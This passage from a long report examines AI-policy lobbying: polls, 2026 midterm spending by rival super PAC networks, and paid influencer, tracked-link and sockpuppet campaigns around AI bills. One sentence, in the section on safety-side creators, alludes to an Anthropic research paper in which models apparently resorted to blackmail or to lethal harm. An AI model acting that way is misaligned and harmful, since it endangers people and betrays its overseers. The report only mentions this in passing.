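A narrower successor, SB 53, came before the legislature in 2025. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, and Anthropic supported it but was not a sponsor, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed it that September.

Congress meanwhile considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Common Sense Media campaigns for children's safety online, and its *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed the ban. Opponents also circulated call and email scripts with blanks for the sender's name and state, much as Andreessen Horowitz had done against SB 1047. When the idea returned that November, Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain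 rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence of public support for such rules in general, but it doesn't settle whether states or Congress should write them.

The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, later announced a survey of the constituents of Jay Obernolte, a Republican who was working on a federal AI bill. *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) reported that 56% opposed his efforts "to weaken" California's AI laws on catastrophic risk, though Obernolte would probably have disputed the word "weaken". The group had already led more than 40 organizations in a letter to Lori Trahan, the Democrat negotiating with him.

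Industry also used polls. The Chamber of Commerce asked voters about AI again after the veto, and CalChamber Alert's *The People's Voice* (2024) reported that 37% expected AI to affect their lives positively and 29% negatively, roughly the reverse of the year before.

In July 2026 Anthropic, which had asked for a weaker SB 1047, paid for a poll on a Massachusetts AI safety bill that would require outside audits. The poll showed 75% support, and GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had paid for it.

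## Election money in 2026

The campaigns over SB 1047 tried to persuade politicians already in office. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, both sides also raised money to influence who would be elected.

### Two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with $100 million promised by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. The group said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or let China take the lead in AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). It wants light national rules that would override state laws. The affiliated super PAC Think Big spends on Democratic races, and another, American Mission, spends on Republican ones. Building the Future, which backs candidates who favor data centers, started running ads only in mid-October 2026.

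Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which rewards friendly candidates in both parties and spends heavily against critics. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

The network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, campaigns for federal regulation through issue ads and has paid for online videos. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Innovation Council Action, a separate nonprofit with a planned budget of $100 million, supports President Trump's AI agenda. David Sacks backs the group, which planned to score lawmakers on their support for that agenda before deciding whom to help or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

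On the safety side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for transparency and stronger oversight of AI companies. It launched to counter the industry-funded Leading the Future, which had started a few months earlier. Public First Action works with three super PACs: Public First, which is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to the nonprofit in July, on top of the $20 million it had given in February.

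### Following one dollar on each side

A super PAC must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), along with what it spends for or against each candidate. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit such as Public First Action can keep its donors' names private. If the nonprofit then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the trail ends there. Each side has one route that the public can follow and one that it can't:

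- Acceleration, visible: Marc Andreessen → Leading the Future → Think Big → spending against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York
- Acceleration, hidden: unnamed donor → Build American AI → ads about AI policy
- Safety, visible: Dario Amodei → Public First → Jobs and Democracy PAC → spending for Bores
- Safety, hidden: unnamed donor → Public First Action → Jobs and Democracy PAC → spending for Bores

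Transformer, whose publisher has taken money from AI safety donors, criticized the hidden funding route on the AI safety side. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it ironic that a group demanding openness from AI companies conceals who pays for its campaigning. Because Anthropic had said that its money could not be used to influence elections, Transformer calculated that at least $5.5 million passed on to the super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the public could not identify.

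Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Its spokesman said it was promoting the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had openly given $500,000 to the Public First super PAC, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". Such arrangements are common in Washington, but neither answer helps voters find out who paid for an ad.

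The nonprofit's contributions to the super PACs had grown to about $24.3 million by September 30, according to three entries in Transformer's tracker of FEC filings (*Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*). If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money came from unnamed donors. Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly, because having $40 million for public education would let the nonprofit spend more of its other income on elections.

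The super PAC Leading the Future, by contrast, names all its donors, as Transformer pointed out, but a lot of money on the acceleration side is also hard to trace. By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while the super PAC's filings up to March 31 show $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. Pledges may explain part of the gap, and private gifts to Build American AI may explain the rest.

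The super PAC can't have paid for most of Build American AI's planned advertising. By the end of March it had spent $24.4 million, of which $23 million went to affiliated election committees, leaving at most $1.4 million for the nonprofit and everything else. If Build American AI spent the $10 million or more it had planned, most of the money came from donors it has not named.

On the safety side, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that only $20 million of the total had come from Anthropic at the time. So both sides may have raised around $60 million from undisclosed sources. But filings show the safety side's undisclosed money reaching super PACs, while Build American AI has concentrated on issue ads.

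Super PACs can also obscure where money goes. Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg that the Campaign Legal Center had filed an FEC complaint against Think Big and American Mission. The center accused them of hiding whom they paid by routing over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence. The allegation concerns who received the money, and the donors were still on record.

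Declared election spending is coordinated, but it is not astroturfing. Leading the Future and Public First plan their messages, pay for them and report the spending under their committees' names, and neither presents its ads as the work of ordinary citizens. A super PAC with an unnamed donor fails the disclosure test, which is a good reason to ask who the donor is, but its ads still come from a declared political committee. Build American AI's work is closer to astroturfing. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an entry in a tracker run by Molly White, a writer critical of the technology lobby, says the nonprofit runs "grassroots" organizing that presents the industry's agenda as having broad public support. Whether that is astroturfing depends on what the participants were paid and what the public was told.

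### How few donors

For the dependence test, the table counts money that each network's super PACs received from outside by September 30, 2026. It excludes transfers between those super PACs to avoid counting the same money twice.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Money from outside | $75.9 million | $29.7 million |
| People named as donors | 6 | 16 |
| Share from the five largest sources | Over 99% | 92% |
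| Share from a nonprofit with unnamed donors | None | 82% |
| Gifts under $200 listed | None | One, of $150 |

The tracker's lists of top donors don't account for about $1 million of the Public First network's income. Even if all of that came from small gifts, they would make up less than 4% of the network's income. Neither network's super PACs have anything like a mass membership.

Counting donors makes Leading the Future look less concentrated than it is, because some gave far more than others. A standard correction is

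effective number of donors = 1 ÷ (the sum of each donor's squared share of the money)

The effective number of donors is 10 when ten donors give equal amounts, and close to 1 when one of the ten gives nearly everything. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, so the network's effective number is 3.7. Counting the two partners as one source and the married couple as another lowers it to 1.8.

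The same calculation is impossible for Public First because only its nonprofit, Public First Action, can disclose how many people its money comes from. It could be a few or thousands. The table counts the nonprofit as one source, which may overstate how much the network depends on a few donors.

On the safety side, Anthropic employees gave about $3.4 million of the $4.3 million that came from named people, including $1 million from Amodei and $600,000 across the three super PACs from Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at the company. Anthropic's condition keeps the company's money out of elections, but its staff are the main disclosed donors. OpenAI similarly says it is not involved in the midterms, and the Brockmans gave in a "personal capacity".

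Both arrangements are legal and probably sincere, since employees can have their own political views. But voters would be right to suspect that a rule favored by a network's donors might help those donors' companies. The Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, treats the two sides as one industry. Its 2026 publication *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's gifts, and argues that such sums drown out everyone else.

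### When the donations stopped

Neither Leading the Future nor Building the Future reported new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Donations had probably begun to decline earlier, since the last large gift on record is dated February 11. Leading the Future's balance fell from $51.1 million at the end of March to $31.5 million at the end of June. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the group moved $20 million to its affiliates during that period, which accounts for the whole fall and leaves room for very little new income.

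Hashim and Irwin report in Transformer that donors are pulling back. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and a representative of the investor Ron Conway, who had given $500,000 to Think Big, said Conway regretted the gift. The backlash is good evidence for the dissent test, because employees publicly opposed a cause their own president was funding and made him change course. Donors may also have made no new gifts because the network still had more than $20 million unspent.

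Safety groups were also raising money and forming new committees. Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers, had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. By mid-October it had announced another $1.65 million in donations and spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who was running for Congress.

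Despite this growth, the largest safety network spent less on candidates than its rival. Once the late reports were in, the Public First network had spent $26.4 million and the Leading the Future network $37.6 million. Gage's tally from early November put the industry's critics ahead, but it also counted smaller safety and populist committees. It included only $27.9 million from pro-industry committees, so it evidently missed some late spending. Anyone who says that one side outspent the other needs to state which committees they counted and on what date.

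The disclosure rules are also weak on late spending. Transformer's *Building the Future* shows that the committee had raised nothing by September 30 and then spent $2.51 million on one Senate race. Later reports name its donors, but a committee formed shortly before an election can buy ads before it has to say who paid for them.

### Results, race by race

The two networks fought most directly over Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. The results of the spending differed across three races.

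| Race | AI network spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June | $8.2 million against Bores from Leading the Future's network, $15 million for him from Public First's | Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina, US Senate, November | About $5.2 million for the Republican Darline Graham from Leading the Future's network | Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews |
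| Nebraska, US Senate, November | About $250,000 for the Republican Pete Ricketts from Public First's network, before his primary | Ricketts won |

Each result is easy to misread. The candidate Leading the Future opposed in New York lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In the race where Public First spent the most, its candidate lost, but the winner favors AI safety rules. In Nebraska, Public First backed Ricketts, who won, but Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, so it would be a mistake to credit the AI safety money with the victory.

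In South Carolina, the AI industry lost its largest bet on a competitive general election, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Stan also notes that in the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. A national swing toward Democrats would have defeated Republicans on both networks' lists, so their losses are weak evidence about what voters think of AI regulation. Public First's conclusion would be better supported if Republicans who favored AI safeguards had done clearly better than those who opposed them.

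### Why a high win rate proves little

Super PACs like to publish their win rates, and Fairshake shows how to get a good one. It told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. On her count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

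overall win rate = (74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 91%

win rate in competitive races = 10 ÷ 18 = 56%

A super PAC that spent small sums only on 74 certain winners would have a perfect record without changing any result. The 56% doesn't measure influence either, because a committee may pick candidates who were already slightly ahead. A better measure is how far a candidate's share of the vote exceeded what independent forecasters expected before the committee spent its money.

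Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found from federal records that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. They had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future then spent heavily for Graham, but most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election went to safe seats. Some of the money barely served the network's purpose, such as the $200,000 it spent supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

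White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the two industries together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the day after the vote. Crypto committees account for most of the $250 million, so these results are a poor guide to AI money alone. The losses are evidence against the idea that a rich patron can buy an election outright, but they don't show that the money had no effect. White argues that much of the crypto super PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and election results don't record the cases where a legislator drops a bill to avoid facing an $8 million campaign.

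### What the groups talked about and what voters wanted

The networks campaigned mostly on subjects that voters already worried about, which suggests they were not creating public opinion. Carson said that voters were "firmly pro-safeguards", and Stewart named children, workers and keeping advanced technology away from China as the causes that united the parties. Leading the Future's leaders said they wanted a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". Public First Action accuses them of fighting regulation privately while claiming to want a federal standard. Leading the Future says it chooses candidates for their commitment to a national framework.

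Both sides had good reason to talk this way. In a September CNN poll, more than three-quarters of Americans had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). In a Gallup poll, 70% opposed building AI data centers in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. Carson and Stewart did not mention extinction in their public pitch, though it worries many of the safety movement's donors. This suggests Public First was following voters' concerns more than creating them, but a voter won over by talk of children and jobs may not know what else the donors hope to achieve.

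Leading the Future was further from public opinion on data centers. It set up Building the Future to support data centers, and spent its largest sum of the autumn on a candidate whose opponent, Andrews, had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews could use that nickname because the public already disliked data centers, and the industry's money could not change that in three weeks.

A vote for Andrews was also a vote on everything besides AI policy that separated the two candidates. Even polls that ask directly about AI regulation can be hard to interpret, as polls on SB 1047 showed. Agreement that AI needs rules is widespread, but a legislator can't tell from it whether those rules should come from Congress or the states, which is the question Leading the Future and its opponents were spending money to decide.

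## Paid influencers and fake accounts

Super PACs must report the ads they buy about candidates, but a company or nonprofit that pays someone to post an opinion about an AI bill usually has no such duty. *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid* (Austin, 2026) reports that California and Texas are the only states that require online creators to disclose payments from political campaigns. People in both parties have used the gap. In 2022, the Democrat John Fetterman's Senate campaign paid the reality TV star Nicole "Snooki" Polizzi to tease his opponent in a video. In 2023, a marketing agency with conservative ties paid influencers to defend Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, after the state House impeached him. So it is reasonable to suspect hidden payments in the AI debate, but each case needs its own proof.

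Most of the evidence comes from Model Republic, published by the Midas Project, the advocacy group Johnston founded. The group is critical of AI companies, so it has a stake in finding industry campaigns. During the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas, it said that Elon Musk had not funded it. But Model Republic's January and February 2026 articles on influencers don't name the group's donors, so readers can't tell from them who paid for the investigation.

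### Thirteen posts against a chip bill

On December 18, 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would require the government to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, and would let Congress block a sale, as it can with arms. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, stood to lose billions of dollars, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, publicly opposed the bill. On January 14, President Trump formally approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, to China. The next morning, conservative influencers began attacking the bill, which had drawn little attention until then.

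Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* quotes 13 posts that 12 accounts published within about 27 hours. Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race, and seven said the bill would strip Trump of power. These matches are weak evidence of a script. "The AI race" is a common phrase, and the bill would have moved some power from the president to Congress, so most opponents would have mentioned it.

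Two other matches are much rarer. Two accounts used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two wrote "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I. The letters look almost the same on a screen, so a writer who pastes the mistake is unlikely to notice it. Several posts also shared a factual error, that Democrats were behind the bill, when every House sponsor was a Republican. A shared error is better evidence of a common source than a shared fact, because people who read the bill for themselves would all find the same facts but would seldom make the same mistake. (Partisans might still assume, without any script, that a bill limiting Trump came from Democrats.)

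However, the common source may have been public. One account, "Not Jerome Powell", is in both of the rare pairs. It posted at 5:30 p.m., about three hours after the other post with the typo and 81 minutes after the other post with the "Deep State" phrase. Its owner could have copied the typo and the phrase from posts already on X, but a private script would explain the matches equally well.

The evidence about payment is weaker still. Model Republic linked six of the 12 accounts to Influenceable, a marketing company that, according to The Texas Tribune (2023), recruits young conservatives to promote political campaigns and films without disclosing the business relationship. Some of the links are substantial. Brad Parscale, who once ran the Trump campaign's digital strategy, owns a company that partners with Influenceable, and the Midas Project later found that another of the 12 had been an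 Influenceable recruiter. Other links are mainly that the account promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a film the company helped market, or defended Paxton, both of which many conservatives did without being paid.

In a hypothetical case where 80% of influencers in a paid network had promoted the film, compared with 50% of similar influencers outside it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.6, enough to raise a 20% suspicion to 29%. Two of the accounts had labeled their posts about another film as a paid partnership but put no such label on the chip posts, either because nobody paid for them or because the payer wanted no label.

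Model Republic wrote that it did not know whether Influenceable had organized the posts, and that a close-knit political community might have passed around talking points without being paid. It asked Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine account holders it could reach for comment on a Friday night, the day before publication, and none of them replied. Laura Loomer, the activist with the largest following of the 12, has strongly denied being paid for her posts.

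Mast went much further and accused Huang on X of using "paid minions". Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), a newswire linked to a conservative website, repeated Model Republic's comparison of the posts but noted that no direct evidence tied the influencers to a paid campaign. Nvidia did not respond to the newswire either. It did give Axios (2026) a statement on the policy, saying that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors", but didn't address who wrote the posts. So other outlets have confirmed that the posts appeared and resembled each other, but nobody has confirmed a payment.

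Influencers who usually support the president also had a good reason to oppose the bill sincerely, without being paid. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, reposted one of the attacks with the word "Correct", and the White House opposed the bill. If somebody did pay for the posts, they achieved little. Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in the spring with cosponsors from both parties, according to his office's *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). In August, Semafor reported that three conservative groups were pressing House leaders to put the bill into the annual defense legislation.

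A similar wave of posts came in February, against a Florida bill to regulate large data centers. Johnston's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* quoted seven posts by five accounts, one of which had also attacked the chip bill. Three of the posts appeared within 40 minutes of each other on a Monday evening. All three addressed the speaker of Florida's House, warned of lost jobs, higher costs for families and damage to Trump's economic program, in that order, and ended by telling Florida to stop the bill. The same outline in different wording is what one would expect if several people, or a language model, had reworded one message.

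Johnston noted that the Florida posts, like those in January, fell within 27 hours. The similarity means little, since the length of a wave depends on which posts an investigator includes. He again suspected Influenceable and again wrote that the evidence was "not a smoking gun". A committee approved the bill 24 to 1 the next day.

### Videos for Build American AI

Comparing wording is unnecessary when people describe an offer they received from a marketing agency. *WIRED* obtained this kind of evidence in spring 2026 about Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the Leading the Future network. International Business Times UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarizes *WIRED*'s findings.

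In the first of the campaign's two phases, influencers spoke well of American AI in ordinary lifestyle videos about family routines or getting more done in a day. In the second, agencies asked for videos warning that China's progress in AI threatened Americans' jobs, data and security. They suggested scripts in which the creator would cook or look after children while mentioning how important it was for the United States to stay ahead. Influencers were offered thousands of dollars a video, with a top rate of $5,000 according to Sedova (2026), who summarized the American reporting for the Russian business magazine *Profil*.

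Some creators took the work, including one who spoke in front of an American flag about how AI helped her in daily life. Others refused because they disliked the emphasis on China or didn't want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages. The refusals make the account more credible, since people who turned down the money had no contract to protect. International Business Times UK's summary includes no reply from Build American AI, but it does include the argument by supporters of the campaign's message that competition with China is real and the United States must invest heavily to stay ahead.

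The sponsor is known here, unlike in January, but it is less clear what viewers knew. Some of the first videos were labeled as ads but often did not make clear who was behind them. A viewer who sees "ad" under a video about family routines may think a software company is selling an app. By contrast, Austin describes a video from California's primary for governor that the influencer Shaka Smith opened by saying "This is an ad." He wrote in the caption that Tom Steyer's campaign had paid him, so viewers could take the candidate's interest into account.

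Build American AI's videos are therefore partly astroturfing. A sponsor directed and paid for them, and the scripts were written to sound like a parent's own thoughts. Videos of this kind fit the definition if they are unlabeled, but less well if they are labeled as ads, because viewers then know that the opinion was paid for. Nobody has published a count of the labeled and unlabeled videos.

### Links that count the clicks

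By November 2026 investigators had found evidence of paid promotion that influencers can't remove by rewording their posts. The marketing firm Urban Legend pays influencers when people click a link or sign up for something, so it has to track which influencer sent each reader. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, by Philip Dowdell, used this tracking system to find more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share a series of mostly pro-industry articles over more than a year.

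Typically, the influencer posted a shortened link that sent the reader to mycreator.studio. That site recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, then sent the reader on to the article. The redirects were almost instant. Dowdell found over 8,000 posts with links that worked this way, most of them unrelated to AI. He treated each promoted web page as one campaign and counted at least two dozen about AI.

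Several facts connect the domain to Urban Legend:

- In 2022 *WIRED* identified another address, exc.to, as one the firm used in its campaigns. By 2021 those links were already passing through mycreator.studio.
- A creator who confirmed to *WIRED* that they had a contract with Urban Legend used exc.to links that worked this way.
- Many of the links end at pages whose addresses name "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. None name another source without also naming Urban Legend.

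An archived December 2023 copy of Urban Legend's web application contains an agreement under which creators "will be paid fees for Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One of the firm's influencers, who had shared more than a hundred of the links, also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm.

A tracked link is much stronger evidence than the matching phrases from January. Two strangers may both write about the AI race, but there is almost no chance that a stranger's link would pass through one marketing firm's tracking domain by accident. The most likely innocent explanation is that someone copied the link from an influencer's post. Investigators can check for this, because a copied link would carry the code of the influencer who posted it first. Even a genuine tracked link doesn't prove that anyone was paid, because under the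 firm's terms a link that nobody clicked would earn nothing.

The links identify the middleman but mostly not the client. Dowdell found one post that was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI. *WIRED* had earlier reported on the group's use of paid influencers from different evidence, and the two sources together make that use the best-confirmed finding on the industry side. The connection to Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that Sacks backs, is weaker. It rests partly on campaigns that promoted articles by the nonprofit's senior policy adviser, and another client who liked the articles could have paid to spread them.

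The only evidence linking Nvidia to the campaigns is that it benefited from them. They promoted the company's letter on open-weight AI, an interview with Huang, and the sale of its chips to China. But they also benefited an administration that wanted to defend the sales, and would benefit any investor who owned Nvidia shares.

The variety of messages also suggests several clients. One of the most common themes was an attack on Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and out of step with Trump. One article making this attack appeared on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative group. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helps fund the network that Build American AI belongs to, and would have had little reason to pay for attacks on his own company. Treating all two dozen campaigns as "the AI industry's campaign" therefore combines sponsors who may have disagreed with each other.

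Some of the promoted articles seem to have been advertisements too. Four of five pieces on the site Trending Politics were filed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published several unsigned policy editorials in its first two months, and Urban Legend campaigns promoted all of them. Upward News, which sells editorial advertisements, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and the first tracked link to it was created within two and a half hours. If a sponsor bought both the article and the posts, readers saw what looked like independent agreement between a publication and several commentators, all paid by the same sponsor. None of the three sites responded to requests for comment, and Urban Legend declined to comment.

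Other outlets repeated the story with more certainty in their headlines. Dowdell wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid, but Udinmwen (2026) presents this as fact in the headline *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*. Radauskas (2026) does the same in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, though the article's summary includes the word "allegedly". Both articles relay Model Republic's investigation and add no evidence.

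### Four hundred accounts that defended Nvidia

Unlike paid influencers, who are real people with reputations to lose, sockpuppets are accounts run under invented identities. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (Johnston, November 10, 2026) describes a network of over 400 accounts that appear to be sockpuppets. They presented themselves as day traders, a nurse's aide, a data scientist and other everyday users. From November 2025 they posted thousands of times on X, Bluesky and Reddit, usually taking Nvidia's side on chip exports. They also attacked Anthropic and dismissed calls to slow the industry down.

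The accounts most often targeted Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for tighter export controls. Dozens of them replied to him, more than 100 times in total. Others insulted members of Congress from both parties, and one posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. Six accounts wrote, in nearly the same words, that Huang had made clear in May that two of Nvidia's newest chips were not going to China.

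Nvidia has many small shareholders, and some of them defend the company online, so hostility to export controls is poor evidence that an account is fake. The six matching replies are better evidence, though fans do repeat each other's arguments. X lists about 80% of the accounts as based in the United States, but for nearly all of those it warns that the location may be inaccurate, which can happen when someone connects through a service that hides where they are. Some privacy-minded Americans use such services, but it would be odd for nearly all of a random group of traders and nurses to do so.

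The accounts' other interests are the strongest evidence of coordination. Johnston found that the same network supported the Rapid Support Forces, a side in Sudan's civil war that the United States has accused of genocide. An Nvidia shareholder has no obvious reason to support that group, and it is even less clear why hundreds of them would do so together. An operator running the accounts for several clients would easily explain the overlap.

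Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that says it has gone out of business. If that is correct, it identifies who ran the accounts but not who hired them. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Midas Project that the company had recently become aware of the accounts and was trying to find their source, but had not yet succeeded. The spokesperson didn't dispute that the accounts exist, which gives some support to that part of the finding. Nothing Johnston reports about the posts contradicts the rest of it.

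The client could also be a chip distributor, a large investor or a foreign buyer. The client may not have known about the fake accounts, just as the broadband companies may not have known about the forged net neutrality comments. X, Bluesky and Reddit hold login records that could show whether one operator ran the accounts, but the client's name would probably have to come from contracts or bank transfers.

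If the accounts are fake, this is the clearest case of astroturfing in the AI debate so far. It is also the case with the least evidence that it had any effect. The accounts mostly replied to other people's posts, and the lawmakers they insulted kept supporting export controls.

### Creators who warn about AI

Safety groups also pay for content, and they talk about it more freely. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described a gathering in Berkeley, California, at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program for experienced online creators. About a dozen took part, including former climate activists and a creator who used to make videos about novels. The fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the program to AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. (The article carries a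 notice that The Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

The 60% rule is the strongest sign of control on this side. It sets the subject of most of a creator's output for two months, though not the opinion, and the fellows heard advice from people who think AI may kill everyone. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, posts mainly about AI and jobs, and most of her audience are women who might not otherwise hear from the AI safety community. The Inquirer doesn't report that organizers wrote scripts or approved videos. It also doesn't name the fellowship's funder or report how much the fellows received.

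ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, sponsors videos directly. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of *SciShow*, a popular science program, drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said there was a "massive awareness gap" with the public and that people now get their information from creators.

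These numbers show that the money bought ControlAI a new audience, but not that viewers agreed with it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. The finding is more believable because it was unwelcome to the people who paid for it, but it predates the summer's security incidents.

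The Future of Life Institute began a program in 2025 to fund AI safety content. It has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to the program's application form. That would pay for 20 videos a month at the top rate reported for Build American AI's videos.

The prospect of more views, like a sponsor, can push a creator toward alarm. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said one of them flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", which he based on a detail deep in an Anthropic research paper. It then reached 10 million views. An investigator who found many creators moving toward frightening titles at the same time might mistake their shared response to YouTube's audience for a script.

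### Disclosure, scripts, freedom and pay

| Campaign | Did viewers learn who paid? | Script | Room to disagree | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act | Nobody named a sponsor, and there may not have been one | Some shared text, perhaps copied in public | Unknown | None shown |
| Build American AI videos | Some carried an ad label, often without a clear funder | Suggested by agencies | Creators could refuse the job | Reportedly up to $5,000 a video |
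| Urban Legend links | Rarely. One AI post named Build American AI | The sponsor chose the article | Unknown | A fee for each click or sign-up |
| Accounts defending Nvidia | No | Near-identical replies | None, if the accounts are fake | Unknown |
| Frame Fellowship | The program is public, but its funder is not named | None reported | Free to choose a view, with a 60% quota on subject | Amount unknown |
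| ControlAI's sponsored videos | ControlAI speaks openly about its deals | None reported | Shown by *SciShow*'s host | Paid, amount unknown |

By these measures, the known safety programs were more open and gave creators more freedom than the known industry ones, especially over scripts. An agency that gives a mother lines to say about China is paying her to express a particular opinion, whereas a program that asks for videos about AI is paying for attention to the subject.

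The payment methods also encourage different behavior. A fixed fee for a video rewards a creator for satisfying the agency. Urban Legend's per-click fee rewards whatever gets people to click, true or not. A fellowship pays for a period of work, so one disappointing video hurts the creator less, but someone who hopes to be invited back still has a reason to please the organizers.

Hank Green, the *SciShow* host, provides the best evidence of independence in any of these cases. After ControlAI paid for an episode, he told the newspaper that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He added that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI company hype and with a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the danger of superintelligence. The creators who turned down the China videos also disagreed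 with their sponsor, but because they made no video, their audiences never heard about it.

It is less certain that the safety side never used the hidden methods. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute described their own programs to a reporter, while investigators found the industry's campaigns by looking for them. Nobody has published a comparable search for tracked links or sockpuppets among accounts that warn about AI. Dowdell's search comes closest to being neutral, because it began with a tracking domain and collected whatever passed through it. Three of the AI articles it found, about one in eight, took a cautionary or pro-safety line. Whoever paid for those used the same mostly unlabeled system as the sponsors on the other side. But Urban Legend is a right-wing firm with a pool of conservative influencers, so a safety group that wanted to pay for posts secretly would probably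 have used an agency whose links nobody has examined.

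## A researcher's resignation and the backlash, September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon posted on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because he feared that AI could kill everyone. His post drew nearly a hundred times as many views as the *SciShow* episode sponsored by ControlAI. Within three weeks, critics had accused safety groups of staging his warning, and safety campaigners had accused the AI industry of staging the criticism.

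### From resignation to backlash

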